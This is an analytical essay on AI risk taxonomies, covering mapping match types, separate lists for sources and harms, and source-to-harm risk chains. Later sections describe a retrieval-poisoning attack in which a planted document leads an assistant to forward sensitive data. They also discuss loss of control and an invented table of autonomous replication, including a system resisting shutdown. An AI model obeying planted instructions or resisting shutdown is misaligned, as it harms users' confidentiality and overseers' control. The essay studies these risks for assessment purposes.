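The entry on disparate impact has ten mappings to eight frameworks. Nine are close matches, one is broad, and none is exact. One close match is to a control requiring an impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in organizations. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they avoid claiming strict equivalence in such cases because a harm and an activity "are not the same kind of thing".

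The rule is sound, but it doesn't justify a close match. A close match indicates less similarity than an exact one, whereas the objection is that the entries differ in kind. Assessing discrimination and suffering it are different kinds of things, so "related" would be the right match type.

The paper's main worked example does not follow even the weaker version of the taxonomy's own rule. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their entry on leaked personal data an exact match to control A.6, "Prevent PII leakage", in AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). PII is personally identifiable information. The exact match is a mistake because a leak is something that happens to people's data, while a control is something a company does. According to a copy of the control on myctrl.tools, evidence for it may include access rules for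 internal dashboards and software that blocks outputs containing personal data. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC itself proposed that incident records list the consequence separately from the control that prevented or limited the loss.

Control A.6 is clearly aimed at leaks of personal data, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the "formal target" of seven frameworks. One could defend the mapping on that basis, but a control is not interchangeable with its target. Someone who searched for companies that had leaked personal data would be badly misled by a list of companies with the control in place.

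The error also spreads, because two entries that exactly match a third also count as exact matches for each other. The entry on leaked data has exact matches in four frameworks, close matches in two and a narrow match in one. The exact matches therefore imply that A.6 is interchangeable with MIT's subdomain on compromised privacy, a privacy clause in AIR 2024, and an entry on personal data in IBM's AI Risk Atlas.

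Another of those implied matches is doubtful, even though neither side is a control. PromptRiskDB's *Exposing personal information*, copied from a record in the MIT repository, places what appears to be the same IBM entry inside the MIT subdomain. The subdomain is broader than IBM's entry because it also covers correctly inferring sensitive information, and SKOS doesn't allow a pair to be both an exact and a broad match.

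Galdon Clavell and colleagues claim that one mapped risk "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". But only four of the seven frameworks are exact matches, including the doubtful ones, so the match types support an exact link for only 6 of the 21 pairs of frameworks. A leak rate is also evidence about a model's behavior, so it would not show that a company had restricted access to its dashboards.

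Galdon Clavell and colleagues used version 2.0.0 for this example. Version 3.0.0 widens the entry to include confidential business information and redirects the old identifier to the new one. Software that followed the redirect and kept the old match types would treat a control for personal data as an exact match to a broader category.

The problem affects more than one entry. In an earlier machine-readable edition, Eticas marked its Governance category as an exact match for ISO/IEC 42001's controls on policies and internal organization. The category covers the risk that a system lacks adequate structures and policies, so the mapping equates lacking them with having them. That edition also linked the impact assessment control closely to unequal outcomes between groups and loosely to environmental impact. Joining these two links would connect discrimination with data centers' electricity use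 only because the same assessment can cover both.

Readers need the match types to avoid such conclusions. In May 2026, Eticas kept them for internal use and left them off its public site. Its *Outcome disparities* page lists "AI system impact assessment" among the corresponding concepts, without a match type.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked the Eticas taxonomy against the twelve risks in NIST AI 600-1 and found that it covered seven directly, four partially and intellectual property not at all. They rightly reported the gap, because telling readers that they need another framework is more useful than offering a weak match. The same policy would have ruled out the exact match with A.6.

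### IBM's mappings

IBM publishes its mappings as part of a set of open-source tools. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes how they combined several risk catalogs in a knowledge graph, a database of entries and the links between them. They store the links in a table format, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM). The schema IBM uses has fields for close, related, narrow and broad mappings, with definitions taken from SKOS.

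The tools also link risks to actions that reduce them, and IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus* lists these links separately from the mappings between taxonomies. Such a link suits leaked data better than a match does, because it can connect a leak to a control without implying that the two are equivalent.

IBM's pages for individual risks are less precise. Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce the page on hallucination, which lists two "related risks" from other catalogs. NIST's "confabulation" is practically a synonym. "Overreliance", from the security organization OWASP, is a user's habit of trusting a system too much. A hallucination is an event, and overreliance is a cause that can turn that event into a harm. The page does not distinguish the synonym from the cause.

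According to IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, people can create mappings by hand, by comparing embeddings, or by asking a language model whether two risks might be related. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts about similar topics usually have similar numbers. Comparing embeddings works well for finding candidates but poorly for choosing the match type. "PII leakage" and "Prevent PII leakage" would probably score as very similar because they share a topic and most of their words. Asking a language model has a similar weakness, since "yes" is the right answer whether one item is a synonym for the other, a cause of it or a remedy for it.

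### Measuring accuracy

Neither the Eticas paper nor the IBM paper gives a figure for the accuracy of its mappings. Eticas auditors make theirs by hand, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues ask readers to treat them as tentative. Bagehorn and colleagues describe how they store mappings but report no test of them. People who classify incidents agree moderately with one another, which suggests that two mappers would often choose different types, but mapping is a different task, so those agreement figures don't apply to it.

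The percentage of pairs a model judges correctly could be misleading. The 24 MIT subdomains and the twelve NIST risks form 288 pairs, most of them unrelated. If 30 pairs corresponded, a program that always answered "no match" would be right in 258 cases, or 90%, while finding none of the matches. A useful test would report how many of the true matches a model finds and how many of its proposed matches are correct.

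An evaluation of a model's mappings would also have to score each match type separately. Calling a synonym "close" instead of "exact" is a small mistake, but calling a control an exact match for a harm is a large one, and the error carries over to every other exact match. Two people would need to label the same sample of pairs independently, with "can lead to" and "is aimed at" among the options, and settle their differences before anyone compared the model's labels with theirs.

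## Separate lists for sources and for harms

The simplest remedy for a mixed list is to split it in two, so that each scenario gets one entry from a list of sources and one from a list of harms. The manufacturer with overlapping rows for misuse, voice cloning and fraud could rewrite its register like this:

| Scenario | Source | Harm | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A call in the finance director's cloned voice | Misuse | Fraud | $1,000,000 |
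| Invoices forged with a chatbot | Misuse | Fraud | $500,000 |
| Malware that stops a factory | Misuse | Lost production | $250,000 |

Misuse costs the company $1.75 million a year when losses are counted by source. Counting by harm gives the same total, $1.5 million from fraud and $250,000 from lost production. The totals agree because each scenario has exactly one entry in each column.

Separate columns also make false gaps easier to recognize. A leaflet for victims of impersonators would have entries only in the harm column, and a laboratory's paper on voice cloning would have entries only in the source column. Readers can see from the blanks that each document describes half of a scenario, so they have less reason to think that either one leaves out a danger.

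All this depends on keeping sources and harms in separate lists. MIT's pair of classifications doesn't do that, because the team divided them mainly by how general they were. Three other designs come closer, but events such as the phone call have no obvious place in a scheme with two lists.

### Three published designs

In an appendix to their catalog of risk sources, Gipiškis and colleagues propose a taxonomy of harms, meant to exclude causal factors, and five dimensions for describing sources.

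For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed academic writing on large-scale threats to whole societies or economies from AI models that can do many different tasks. They selected 86 documents from 1,781 search results and used them to compile one table of 13 types of risk and another of 50 sources of risk. Slattery, who led the MIT repository, also took part. The team describes the result as an initial version because they read the documents quickly and were still coding them more thoroughly.

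The European Union's design matters most in practice. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has an appendix that lists types of risk separately from sources. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta.

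### Do the harm lists contain only harms?

The harm taxonomy by Gipiškis and colleagues has two halves. One covers direct harms, which result from what AI systems produce or do. Its 18 most specific entries name several kinds of thing:

| What the entry names | Entries | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harm | Child harm; self-harm; economic harm; discrimination and bias | 4 |
| Something that could be damaged | Cybersecurity; financial markets; critical infrastructure; other physical systems; privacy | 5 |
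| A kind of output | Violence and extremism; hate and toxicity; sexual content; dangerous content | 4 |
| A kind of conduct | Political usage; deception; manipulation; criminal activities | 4 |
| A technology | Autonomous weapons | 1 |

Most readers will take "critical infrastructure" to mean "harm to critical infrastructure", so nine of the entries work as harms. The other nine describe what a system produces, what people do with it or what they build. Much of this mixture comes from NIST AI 600-1 and AIR 2024, from which Gipiškis and colleagues took most of these categories.

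Their definition of harm as a negative event or social development that entails damage or loss offers a partial defense, because an event can count as a harm if the loss is part of it. Fraud meets this definition, but political usage doesn't, since a campaign that uses a chatbot to write its leaflets may hurt nobody. They also argue that harmful content does its damage directly. That is true of a threat that somebody reads, but instructions for making a nerve agent hurt nobody until someone follows them.

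The cloned-voice fraud fits at least four of the entries: deception (the example given is fraud), manipulation (the example given is deepfakes), economic harm, and criminal activities. A company that used this list for its harm column would need a rule for choosing one entry, or it would again count the fraud several times.

The other half of the taxonomy covers negative externalities, such as the environmental damage from the energy that AI hardware uses. All five entries are harms, but they are grouped by source: manufacturing AI hardware, running it, and other effects of developing and using AI. Environmental harm appears twice, once for the exploitation of natural resources and once for energy use, so a reader who wants the total has to combine the two. The division between direct harms and externalities also depends on what caused the harm, so a causal factor still shapes the whole taxonomy.

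Uuk and colleagues do better, since eight of their 13 types are harms or close to it: damage to democracy, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights and non-humans, discrimination, concentrated power, and irreversible social change. The other five are doubtful as harms, and each closely resembles an entry in the same paper's list of sources.

| Type of risk | Description, in short | Unit | Close relative among the sources |
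| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | AI acts against human interests because of misalignment, loss of control or "rogue AI" | Event | AI objectives misaligned with human intentions |
| Governance | AI is so complex and changes so fast that regulation and oversight fail | Cause | Rapid development outpacing regulation |
| Information | AI influences communication and information systems on a large scale | Event | Widespread use of persuasion tools |
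| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races and geopolitical instability | Event | Geopolitical competition for superiority |
| Warfare | AI amplifies the effectiveness or failures of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Capability | Weaponization capabilities |

A loss of control can reasonably be called a harm. People who can no longer decide their own affairs have lost something valuable, even if someone else makes those decisions well. For example, an adult under an unnecessary guardianship has reason to complain even if the guardian manages the money perfectly.

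But Uuk and colleagues describe "control" as one of the reasons why AI acts against human interests, along with misalignment, and they don't specify what people lose as a result. People could lose their lives, their savings or nothing at all. A scenario about a misaligned system would get "misaligned objectives" from the source list and "control" from the list of risks, and the two labels together would be hardly more informative than either alone. "Control" would belong in a harm list if its description were about people permanently losing the power to decide.

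The Code's list is the most consistent. Samwald and colleagues name five types of risk, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Each type is defined by what could be harmed, not by the source of the harm. The types are also very broad, and Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap. Ransomware in a hospital could endanger health, safety and public security at once, so choosing a single label for it would be close to arbitrary.

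The list gets less consistent when Samwald and colleagues add examples, but their prepositions help tell the entries apart. They write about risks "of" major accidents, which are events; risks "to" privacy, the environment or democratic processes, which can suffer damage; and risks "from" concentration of power or illegal content, which can contribute to damage. A compiler could sort the entries in any catalog by checking which preposition fits after "risk".

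Separate lists also handle irreversibility better. Uuk and colleagues treat "irreversible change" as a type of risk alongside the economy and the environment, although changes to either can be irreversible. The Code instead treats being difficult or impossible to reverse as a characteristic that any systemic risk can have, along with speed and a tendency to set off other risks.

### Do the source lists contain only sources?

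Gipiškis and colleagues don't list sources at all in their appendix. They describe each source on five dimensions:

- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional or partially intentional
- **Entity:** human, AI or a combination
- **Failure dynamics:** isolated failure or system failure
- **Technical attributes:** a capability of the AI or an inadequacy
- **Stage:** before or after deployment

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 possible descriptions. Intent, entity and stage closely resemble the three variables of MIT's Causal Taxonomy. The voice-cloning fraud would be classified as intentional, human, isolated, due to a capability, and post-deployment.

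Identifying the source of a harm helps in choosing safeguards. For intentional misuse, Gipiškis and colleagues recommend usage policies and, for riskier models, checks on who the customers are. For harm that an AI system triggers by itself, they recommend human oversight.

Two of the dimensions are hard to apply. Opacity doesn't clearly fit as either a capability or an inadequacy, because it isn't something the system can do, and the appendix divides inadequacies into problems with data, training performance and reward signals. Gipiškis and colleagues admit that the boundary can be unclear, since a model that generates falsehoods could be showing an ability to write fiction or a failure to tell the truth.

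Failure dynamics is harder to fit into a scheme that separates sources from harms, because it describes the link between the two lists. In an isolated failure, the harm matches what went wrong, as when a model that produces false content contributes to misinformation. In a system failure, the harm doesn't match what went wrong, or it comes from an interaction between parts. The paper's example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when the stock market briefly collapsed partly because trading algorithms interacted, although each one worked as intended. A coder therefore has to know the harm to decide whether it matches the failure.

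Of the 50 sources collected by Uuk and colleagues, only "Exploitation in AI development" is clearly a harm. It concerns the outsourcing of work such as data labeling to low-income countries. A sample of every fifth entry in the alphabetical list contains this harm and nine other entries. Four are causes: AI in totalitarian regimes, limited human oversight, development that outpaces regulation, and winner-take-all dynamics. Three are properties, such as indifference to human values, and two are capabilities (replacing humans and trading).

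A list of sources alone still mixes units, because causes, capabilities and properties can all be sources. The cloned-voice fraud has one of each. The manufacturer's register avoided this problem only because it listed misuse and left out voice cloning. If it had listed both, two colleagues could have filed the same call under different sources. The total would still be correct, but the share due to misuse would depend on who filed each call.

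Samwald and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing sources into 14 model capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances and other" sources. Affordances are the means and access a system has, such as tools or a connection to physical equipment. With this scheme, a company could record one capability, one propensity and one affordance for each scenario, which would leave its staff less to disagree about.

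Most entries in the first two groups belong there. One exception is "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which defines a capability by the harm it could cause. The third group is mixed, as its heading suggests. It includes access to tools and the model's release strategy, but also a lack of explainability, which is a property, and inappropriate use, which is a cause. Autonomy appears in two groups, as the capability to operate autonomously and as the degree of autonomy that human oversight allows. Listing both is defensible because a system able to work alone for a week may still have to ask permission at every step.

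### The four specified risks

After the separate lists, Samwald and colleagues name four specified systemic risks: CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offense, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses the same four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework. Every provider that signs the chapter must treat all four as systemic. Other risks, such as those to privacy or the environment, count only if the provider's analysis identifies them as systemic.

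The four labels again mix different kinds of things, since CBRN is a field of weapons and loss of control is an event. The definitions are more alike. Three of them concern "enabling" an attack or accident with CBRN materials, a large-scale cyberattack, or the distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do, so each joins a capability to the event it makes possible. Loss of control means that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its definition adds eight possible origins, including misalignment, self-replication and power-seeking, all of which have counterparts in the lists of capabilities and propensities.

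None of the four is a harm. Only the definition of harmful manipulation specifies what would be harmed, which is democratic processes and fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues say they based the four on the five types of risk, but they don't indicate which type each belongs to, and a biological attack could belong to several. So in the chain from sources to harms, the part of the appendix that binds every signatory falls between the two lists it came from.

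This is partly because the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A risk described only as a harm, with no link to those capabilities, wouldn't meet the definition.

While the Code was still a draft, Benifei (2025) and other representatives of the co-legislators who had negotiated the Act objected to a related confusion. In a letter to Commission Vice-President Virkkunen, they complained that the draft confused the capability-based criteria for deciding which models fall under the strictest rules with the actual risks these models pose to society. The final text lists capabilities as potential sources of risk, which addresses part of the complaint, but three of the four risks that every signatory must address are still defined by what a model enables.

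The appendix appears to have stayed the same in 2026. The European Commission gives the Code's publication date as 10 July 2025 and mentions no revision. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a news item from a digital policy project, reports that the signatories and the EU's AI Office met in July 2026 to discuss how to apply the chapter, for example by analyzing how people use models after release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a guide dated 28 October, also uses the 2025 numbering when interpreting the commitments.

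Providers share risk labels, but according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, their evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The Code lets each provider decide how many scenarios to develop for a risk and how detailed to make them, as long as they are appropriate. Two companies can therefore follow the Code while putting very different scenarios under "CBRN".

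### Sources found in real incidents

A source list can also start from incidents that have already happened. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET report, identifies six ways in which AI systems have led to harm. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, when developers build a system for a harmful purpose
- misuse, when someone uses a system to do harm against its developer's intentions
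- attacks on AI systems

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, such as errors and biased output
- failures of human oversight
- integration harm, when a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has deployed it

Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already analyzed, then checked them against a random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database. AI failures played a part in 89 of the sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism.

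A case from the United Kingdom shows how two sources of harm can combine. A testing organization used voice recognition software to detect people who had sent someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have made anybody doubt it. Human reviewers nevertheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government canceled visas based on their decisions. A register that allowed only one source per scenario would have to leave out either the software's failure or the reviewers' failure, although the first calls for better software and the second for better reviewers.

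Two of the six names include the word "harm", but none of the mechanisms specifies who lost what. Several of the mechanisms are events, such as a cyberattack on an AI system, but Gipiškis and colleagues put cyberattacks in their harm taxonomy. If two organizations each applied one of these schemes correctly, one would record a cyberattack that disabled a hospital's AI system as a source and the other would record it as a harm.

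Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities. The evidence is a set of cases in which specialized systems did damage. Starbucks, for instance, used a scheduling algorithm that changed workers' shifts at short notice, which made their hours and pay unpredictable. Hoffmann didn't calculate a correlation, which would require measuring each system's capability and estimating how widely people used it. A simple system with millions of users can appear in many incidents even if each use is fairly safe. The AI Incident Database also depends on journalists, who prefer some stories to others.

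In this finding, "capability" means a model's general power, often measured by the computing power used to train it. Hoffmann criticizes policies that use general power to predict how much harm a model will do. A specific ability can still be essential to a harm, as voice cloning was to the fraud against the grandmother, even though a voice-cloning model may need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. The finding covers only what had happened by 2025. In the break-in at Hugging Face a year later, the agents' hacking skill was plainly part of the cause.

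Even with these limits, the incidents are a good argument against a source list that contains only capabilities. Many of the 89 failures happened because a system did its job badly, and a test for dangerous abilities would not have caught them.

The source column is also harder to fill than the harm column. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not determine whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one, because outsiders usually can't identify the model involved. The grandmother knows she lost €9,000 but not which software produced the voice. Totals by source will therefore include many guesses or leave out many incidents, even where the totals by harm are sound.

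### Which source leads to which harm

The two lists don't record which source leads to which harm. Uuk and colleagues list 50 sources and 13 types of risk, which allows 650 pairs. Some of their descriptions suggest a pair, such as biased training data and discriminatory output, but no table connects the two lists. Uuk and colleagues also write that systemic risks often have more than one source and tend to build up gradually, so a single pair would describe many of them badly. The Eticas taxonomy does have a mechanisms field beside each harm, but many of those mechanisms are forms of the harm.

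The missing links matter most when organizations publish only totals. Suppose that two companies, Hazel and Rowan, each report 20 incidents. Each attributes 10 to misuse and 10 to AI failures, and each counts 10 financial losses and 10 injuries. Their reports look identical, but the incidents behind them could be these:

| | Misuse, financial loss | Misuse, injury | AI failure, financial loss | AI failure, injury |
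| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rowan | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If stricter checks on customers could prevent all misuse, they would end only the financial losses at Hazel and only the injuries at Rowan.

How much the totals reveal depends on how lopsided they are. If n incidents include s with a given source and h with a given harm, the number x with both must satisfy

max(0, s + h − n) ≤ x ≤ min(s, h).

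At each company, 10 of the 20 incidents involved misuse and 10 involved financial loss, so the number involving both could be anything from 0 to 10. If 19 of the 20 had involved misuse and 19 had involved financial loss, at least 18 would have involved both, and the separate totals would be almost as informative as a count of each pairing of source and harm.

Companies could avoid this problem by publishing the pairs, as the manufacturer's register does. But a pair gives only the source and the harm, not the steps between them. The register lists both the cloned call and the forged invoices as "misuse" leading to "fraud", with a combined expected loss of $1.5 million a year. A manager who saw only that figure might buy the call-back system if the supplier cut its price from $2 million to $1.2 million. The system would stop the calls, which cost $1 million a year, but not the forged invoices.

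## Tracing each risk from source to harm

If the manufacturer's register had described its first fraud as "a criminal clones the finance director's voice, phones the treasury department and gets money sent abroad", a manager could see that a call-back system would come after the call and before the transfer.

The second remedy for a mixed list is to record each risk as a chain like this one. The record keeps causes, capabilities, events and harms, but gives each its own place in the order. Published versions differ in how many links they use and which they put first.

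### Six catastrophes in three links

Chin uses three links, called hazard, event and consequence, for six catastrophic risks that researchers often discuss.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | A model with CBRN capabilities | Release of a CBRN agent | Mass injury and loss of life |
| Cyber offense | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | A cyberattack | Compromised infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, more international conflict |
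| Sudden loss of control | An AI with superintelligent capabilities | The AI creates biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labor | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centers | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | A destabilized geopolitical environment | Could be almost anything | International conflict and wars |

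The hazard column still mixes units, since four entries are capabilities, one is a type of facility and one is a political situation. This causes few problems here because the rest of each row shows what the hazard could lead to.

The rows also separate risks that a list of events would merge. Biological weapons appear under both CBRN and sudden loss of control. Under CBRN, a person makes and releases the weapon with an AI system's help. Under sudden loss of control, the AI system does this itself, in a fictional scenario that Chin cites. Checks on customers might stop the person but would be useless against the AI system. For the loss-of-control case, Chin recommends halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

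Chin works out the biological case in more detail:

1. A developer builds and releases a biological design tool, an AI system that helps people design biological material.
2. A malicious actor uses the tool to help design a dangerous agent.
3. The actor produces the agent.
4. The actor releases it, which is the event.
5. People fall ill and die, which is the consequence.

A developer could reduce what the tool can do, and a government could prepare for a pandemic so that fewer people die. Tracing the steps also helps identify what AI adds. In September 2025, Chin reported no credible claims that AI models had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon, so the concern was that they would make steps on known routes easier. Chin describes the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The attacker had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew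 how to grow, dry and store the spores. An AI system might give an amateur some of that knowledge, but the amateur would still need the equipment.

Chin counts the capability as the hazard because the same ability can serve medical research or an attack, and because developers already test for it. The choice is partly subjective, since a laboratory safety officer might prefer to call the pathogen the hazard. In a one-column list, they would write different entries. The five steps include both the tool and the pathogen, so Chin and the officer could disagree about which one to call the hazard and still see that they are describing the same attack.

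The three-link summary loses this advantage because it leaves out the attacker. Its phrase "a model with CBRN capabilities" also covers both chatbots and design tools, although researchers disagree about how much chatbots alone would help an attacker.

### Searching from both ends

A longer chain comes from probabilistic risk assessment, a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely a series of failures is and how much damage it would do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, sort the hazards of AI into four categories. The project's website, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, gives the entries under each:

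- **Capabilities**, such as deductive reasoning and situational awareness
- **Domain knowledge**, such as life sciences and software engineering
- **Affordances**, such as access to tools, and speed and scale
- **Impact domains**, such as people's bodies, social cohesion and biodiversity

The first three categories contain sources, and the fourth contains the places where harm appears. "Hazard" therefore again covers both ends of the chain, but readers can tell from an entry's category which end it belongs to.

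A risk pathway connects source to harm through six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues describe an attack on an assistant that looks up answers in a collection of documents, and the table applies these elements to it. The last column adds the unit for each element.

| Element | In the example | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its collection by itself | Capability |
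| Hazard next to the source | Somebody could plant a document with hidden instructions | Cause |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes and stores the document | Event |
| Propagation operator | The assistant later retrieves the document for an ordinary question and follows the instructions | Link between events |
| Hazard next to the end | The assistant forwards sensitive data to an outsider | Event |
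| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security, with a breach of confidentiality as the harm | Harm |

Assessors can build such a pathway in either direction. They might start with a system's reasoning ability and work forward through a software flaw to a disruption of critical infrastructure, or start with mass manipulation and work backward to the abilities and knowledge it would require. Alder and Birch, the invented developers who labeled the same three threats, one by capability and the other by harm, would have produced matching records if each had traced the threats to the other end of the pathway.

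The framework also covers harm from systems that do something badly. A system that plans well but doesn't understand side effects can carry out an unsafe plan competently, and a test of its planning ability alone would give a reassuring result.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap because they value coverage more than clear boundaries. An assessor may therefore find the same attack twice, once by starting from cybersecurity knowledge and once by starting from damage to public institutions. In a register that lists only headings, the attack would appear as two risks. If the assessor has written out both pathways from source to harm, the duplicate is easy to spot and delete.

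Most of these pathways have no record of past failures, so the framework has assessors choose broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as powers of ten, and write down the assumptions behind each choice.

### A chain that software can read

Companies that want to exchange chains from source to harm need a common format. An ontology, which is a formal set of concepts and relations that software can process, can provide one. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which has 56 classes of concept. In AIRO, an AI system has a risk, and the risk has sources, consequences, impacts, a likelihood and a severity.

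AIRO separates consequences from impacts to reconcile the two traditions behind the standards. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk for someone's objectives, as in ISO's vocabulary. An impact is the effect of that outcome on individuals, groups, society or the environment, which is the AI Act's focus.

One of the paper's examples is Uber's facial recognition check for drivers. Drivers whom the system failed to recognize twice in a row lost their contracts with Uber and their driver and vehicle licenses. Many reported failures involved drivers from ethnic minorities. One reasonable way to record this in AIRO is to enter the failed identification as the consequence and the driver's lost livelihood as the impact. A company that recorded only the consequence would miss the harm to drivers.

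AIRO also lets a company attach a control to any part of the chain. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be assaulted again, and the estimate affects whether she gets protection. Ambiguous questions in the victim's questionnaire could make the estimate too low. Officers could raise it, but according to an audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite, they mostly trusted the system despite warning signs. A chain that places this control between the estimate and the decision on protection shows that a victim's protection can depend on officers using it, whereas a checklist would show only that the system had human oversight.

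Events fit less well. ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event, but Golpayegani and colleagues replaced "event" with "risk" in that definition, and "event" is not among the eight concepts they took from ISO's risk vocabulary. The phone call in the cloned-voice fraud would have to be classed as a risk or a consequence. The companion vocabulary, VAIR, is much more detailed at the start of the chain than at the end, with 44 risk sources but only four consequences and five impacts.

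The paper demonstrates the two vocabularies on one invented system and two real ones, and acknowledges that this evaluation is limited. But other researchers have found AIRO useful, including the IBM team whose mapping tools build on it.

### Failures and harms in 499 incidents

Chains about catastrophes are mostly guesses about the future, but Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) based *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* on 499 publicly reported incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC's repository. For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harmed groups, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They identified 41 harms and 14 types of failure, called failure modes, which they grouped by stage.

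| Stage where the failure arose | Number | Most common failure mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

The stage counts add up to 540 because some incidents involved failures at more than one stage. Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the incidents. Many of these incidents involved deepfakes, such as imitations of company executives used in fraud.

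The best argument for recording several links comes from cases in which someone gave a court false information that an AI system had made up. Li and colleagues recorded two failures in these cases, hallucination by the system and improper use by the person who didn't check its output, and concluded that the harm needed both. Raters in *Evaluation Blindness* had to pick one class for such cases, which left out part of the explanation.

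Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, so a record that lists only the user and the system would omit the victim in most cases. The grandmother, for example, never used the voice-cloning service.

Li and colleagues say that their data show which failures and harms occur together, but that incident reports rarely prove that one caused the other. When a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst. For example, after a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered for it. Some of the 499 chains therefore end in a harm that may never have happened. The counts also rely on public reports, so they probably include too many deepfakes and too few badly cleaned datasets.

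### Autonomous replication as a chain

The term "autonomous replication" does not specify a harm, and publications define the capability slightly differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an AI agent installing a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the corresponding capability also includes making money, buying computing power with it and improving the copies. A system could easily meet the first definition but fail the second because nobody would pay for its work.

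The 2023 definition doesn't require the system to steal its own model weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If somebody else had already leaked or stolen them, the system wouldn't need to escape from anyone before spreading.

The rest of the chain depends on who starts the copying and on what the copies do. These four examples are invented:

| Cause | What the copies do | Harm |
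| --- | --- | --- |
| A gang tells an agent to spread and earn money | They make thousands of scam calls | Victims lose their savings |
| An engineer tells an agent to keep a service running at any cost | They fill a computer cluster that a hospital also uses | Patients get treatment late |
| A system resists its developer's attempt to shut it down | They keep running after the developer switches off the original | People lose control of a system that may go on to do other damage |
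| A researcher tests an agent on ten sealed machines | They run until Friday, when the researcher deletes them | None |

The 2023 paper anticipates the first and third rows, warning that replication could make systems more dangerous both when people direct them to do harm and when they cause harm by themselves after a severe alignment failure. The second row resembles effects described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, where copies take up too many resources and disrupt other services. In one of its experiments, an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down, which gives the agent a reason to copy itself without anyone intending harm.

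Different safeguards work on different rows. A cap on the number of machines per account would protect the hospital, but the gang could get around it by opening more accounts. Identity checks by companies that rent out computers would hinder the gang and perhaps the system that resists shutdown, but they wouldn't stop the engineer, who is a legitimate customer.

The capability also matters more in some rows than in others. The gang could have rented the machines and installed the software by hand, so replication only saves it work. In the third row, the shutdown fails because of replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls autonomous replication an existential risk because it could enable a permanent loss of human control. That claim is about the chain in the third row, and "could enable" covers several steps that a threat model would have to spell out.

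### Opacity as a condition

Opacity doesn't fit into the table above because it is a condition that changes the odds at several steps.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The chance that the agent has learned a faulty rule for choosing bank accounts is 0.5. If it has, the chance that it sends a large payment to the wrong account within a year is 0.1. If that happens, the chance that the staff don't notice until the money is gone is 0.2. The chance of losing the money this way is

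0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%.

Suppose the staff can't find out why the agent chose a particular account, and so miss twice as many wrong payments. The last factor rises to 0.4 and the result to 2%. The chain still has three steps, because opacity isn't an event between the payment and the loss.

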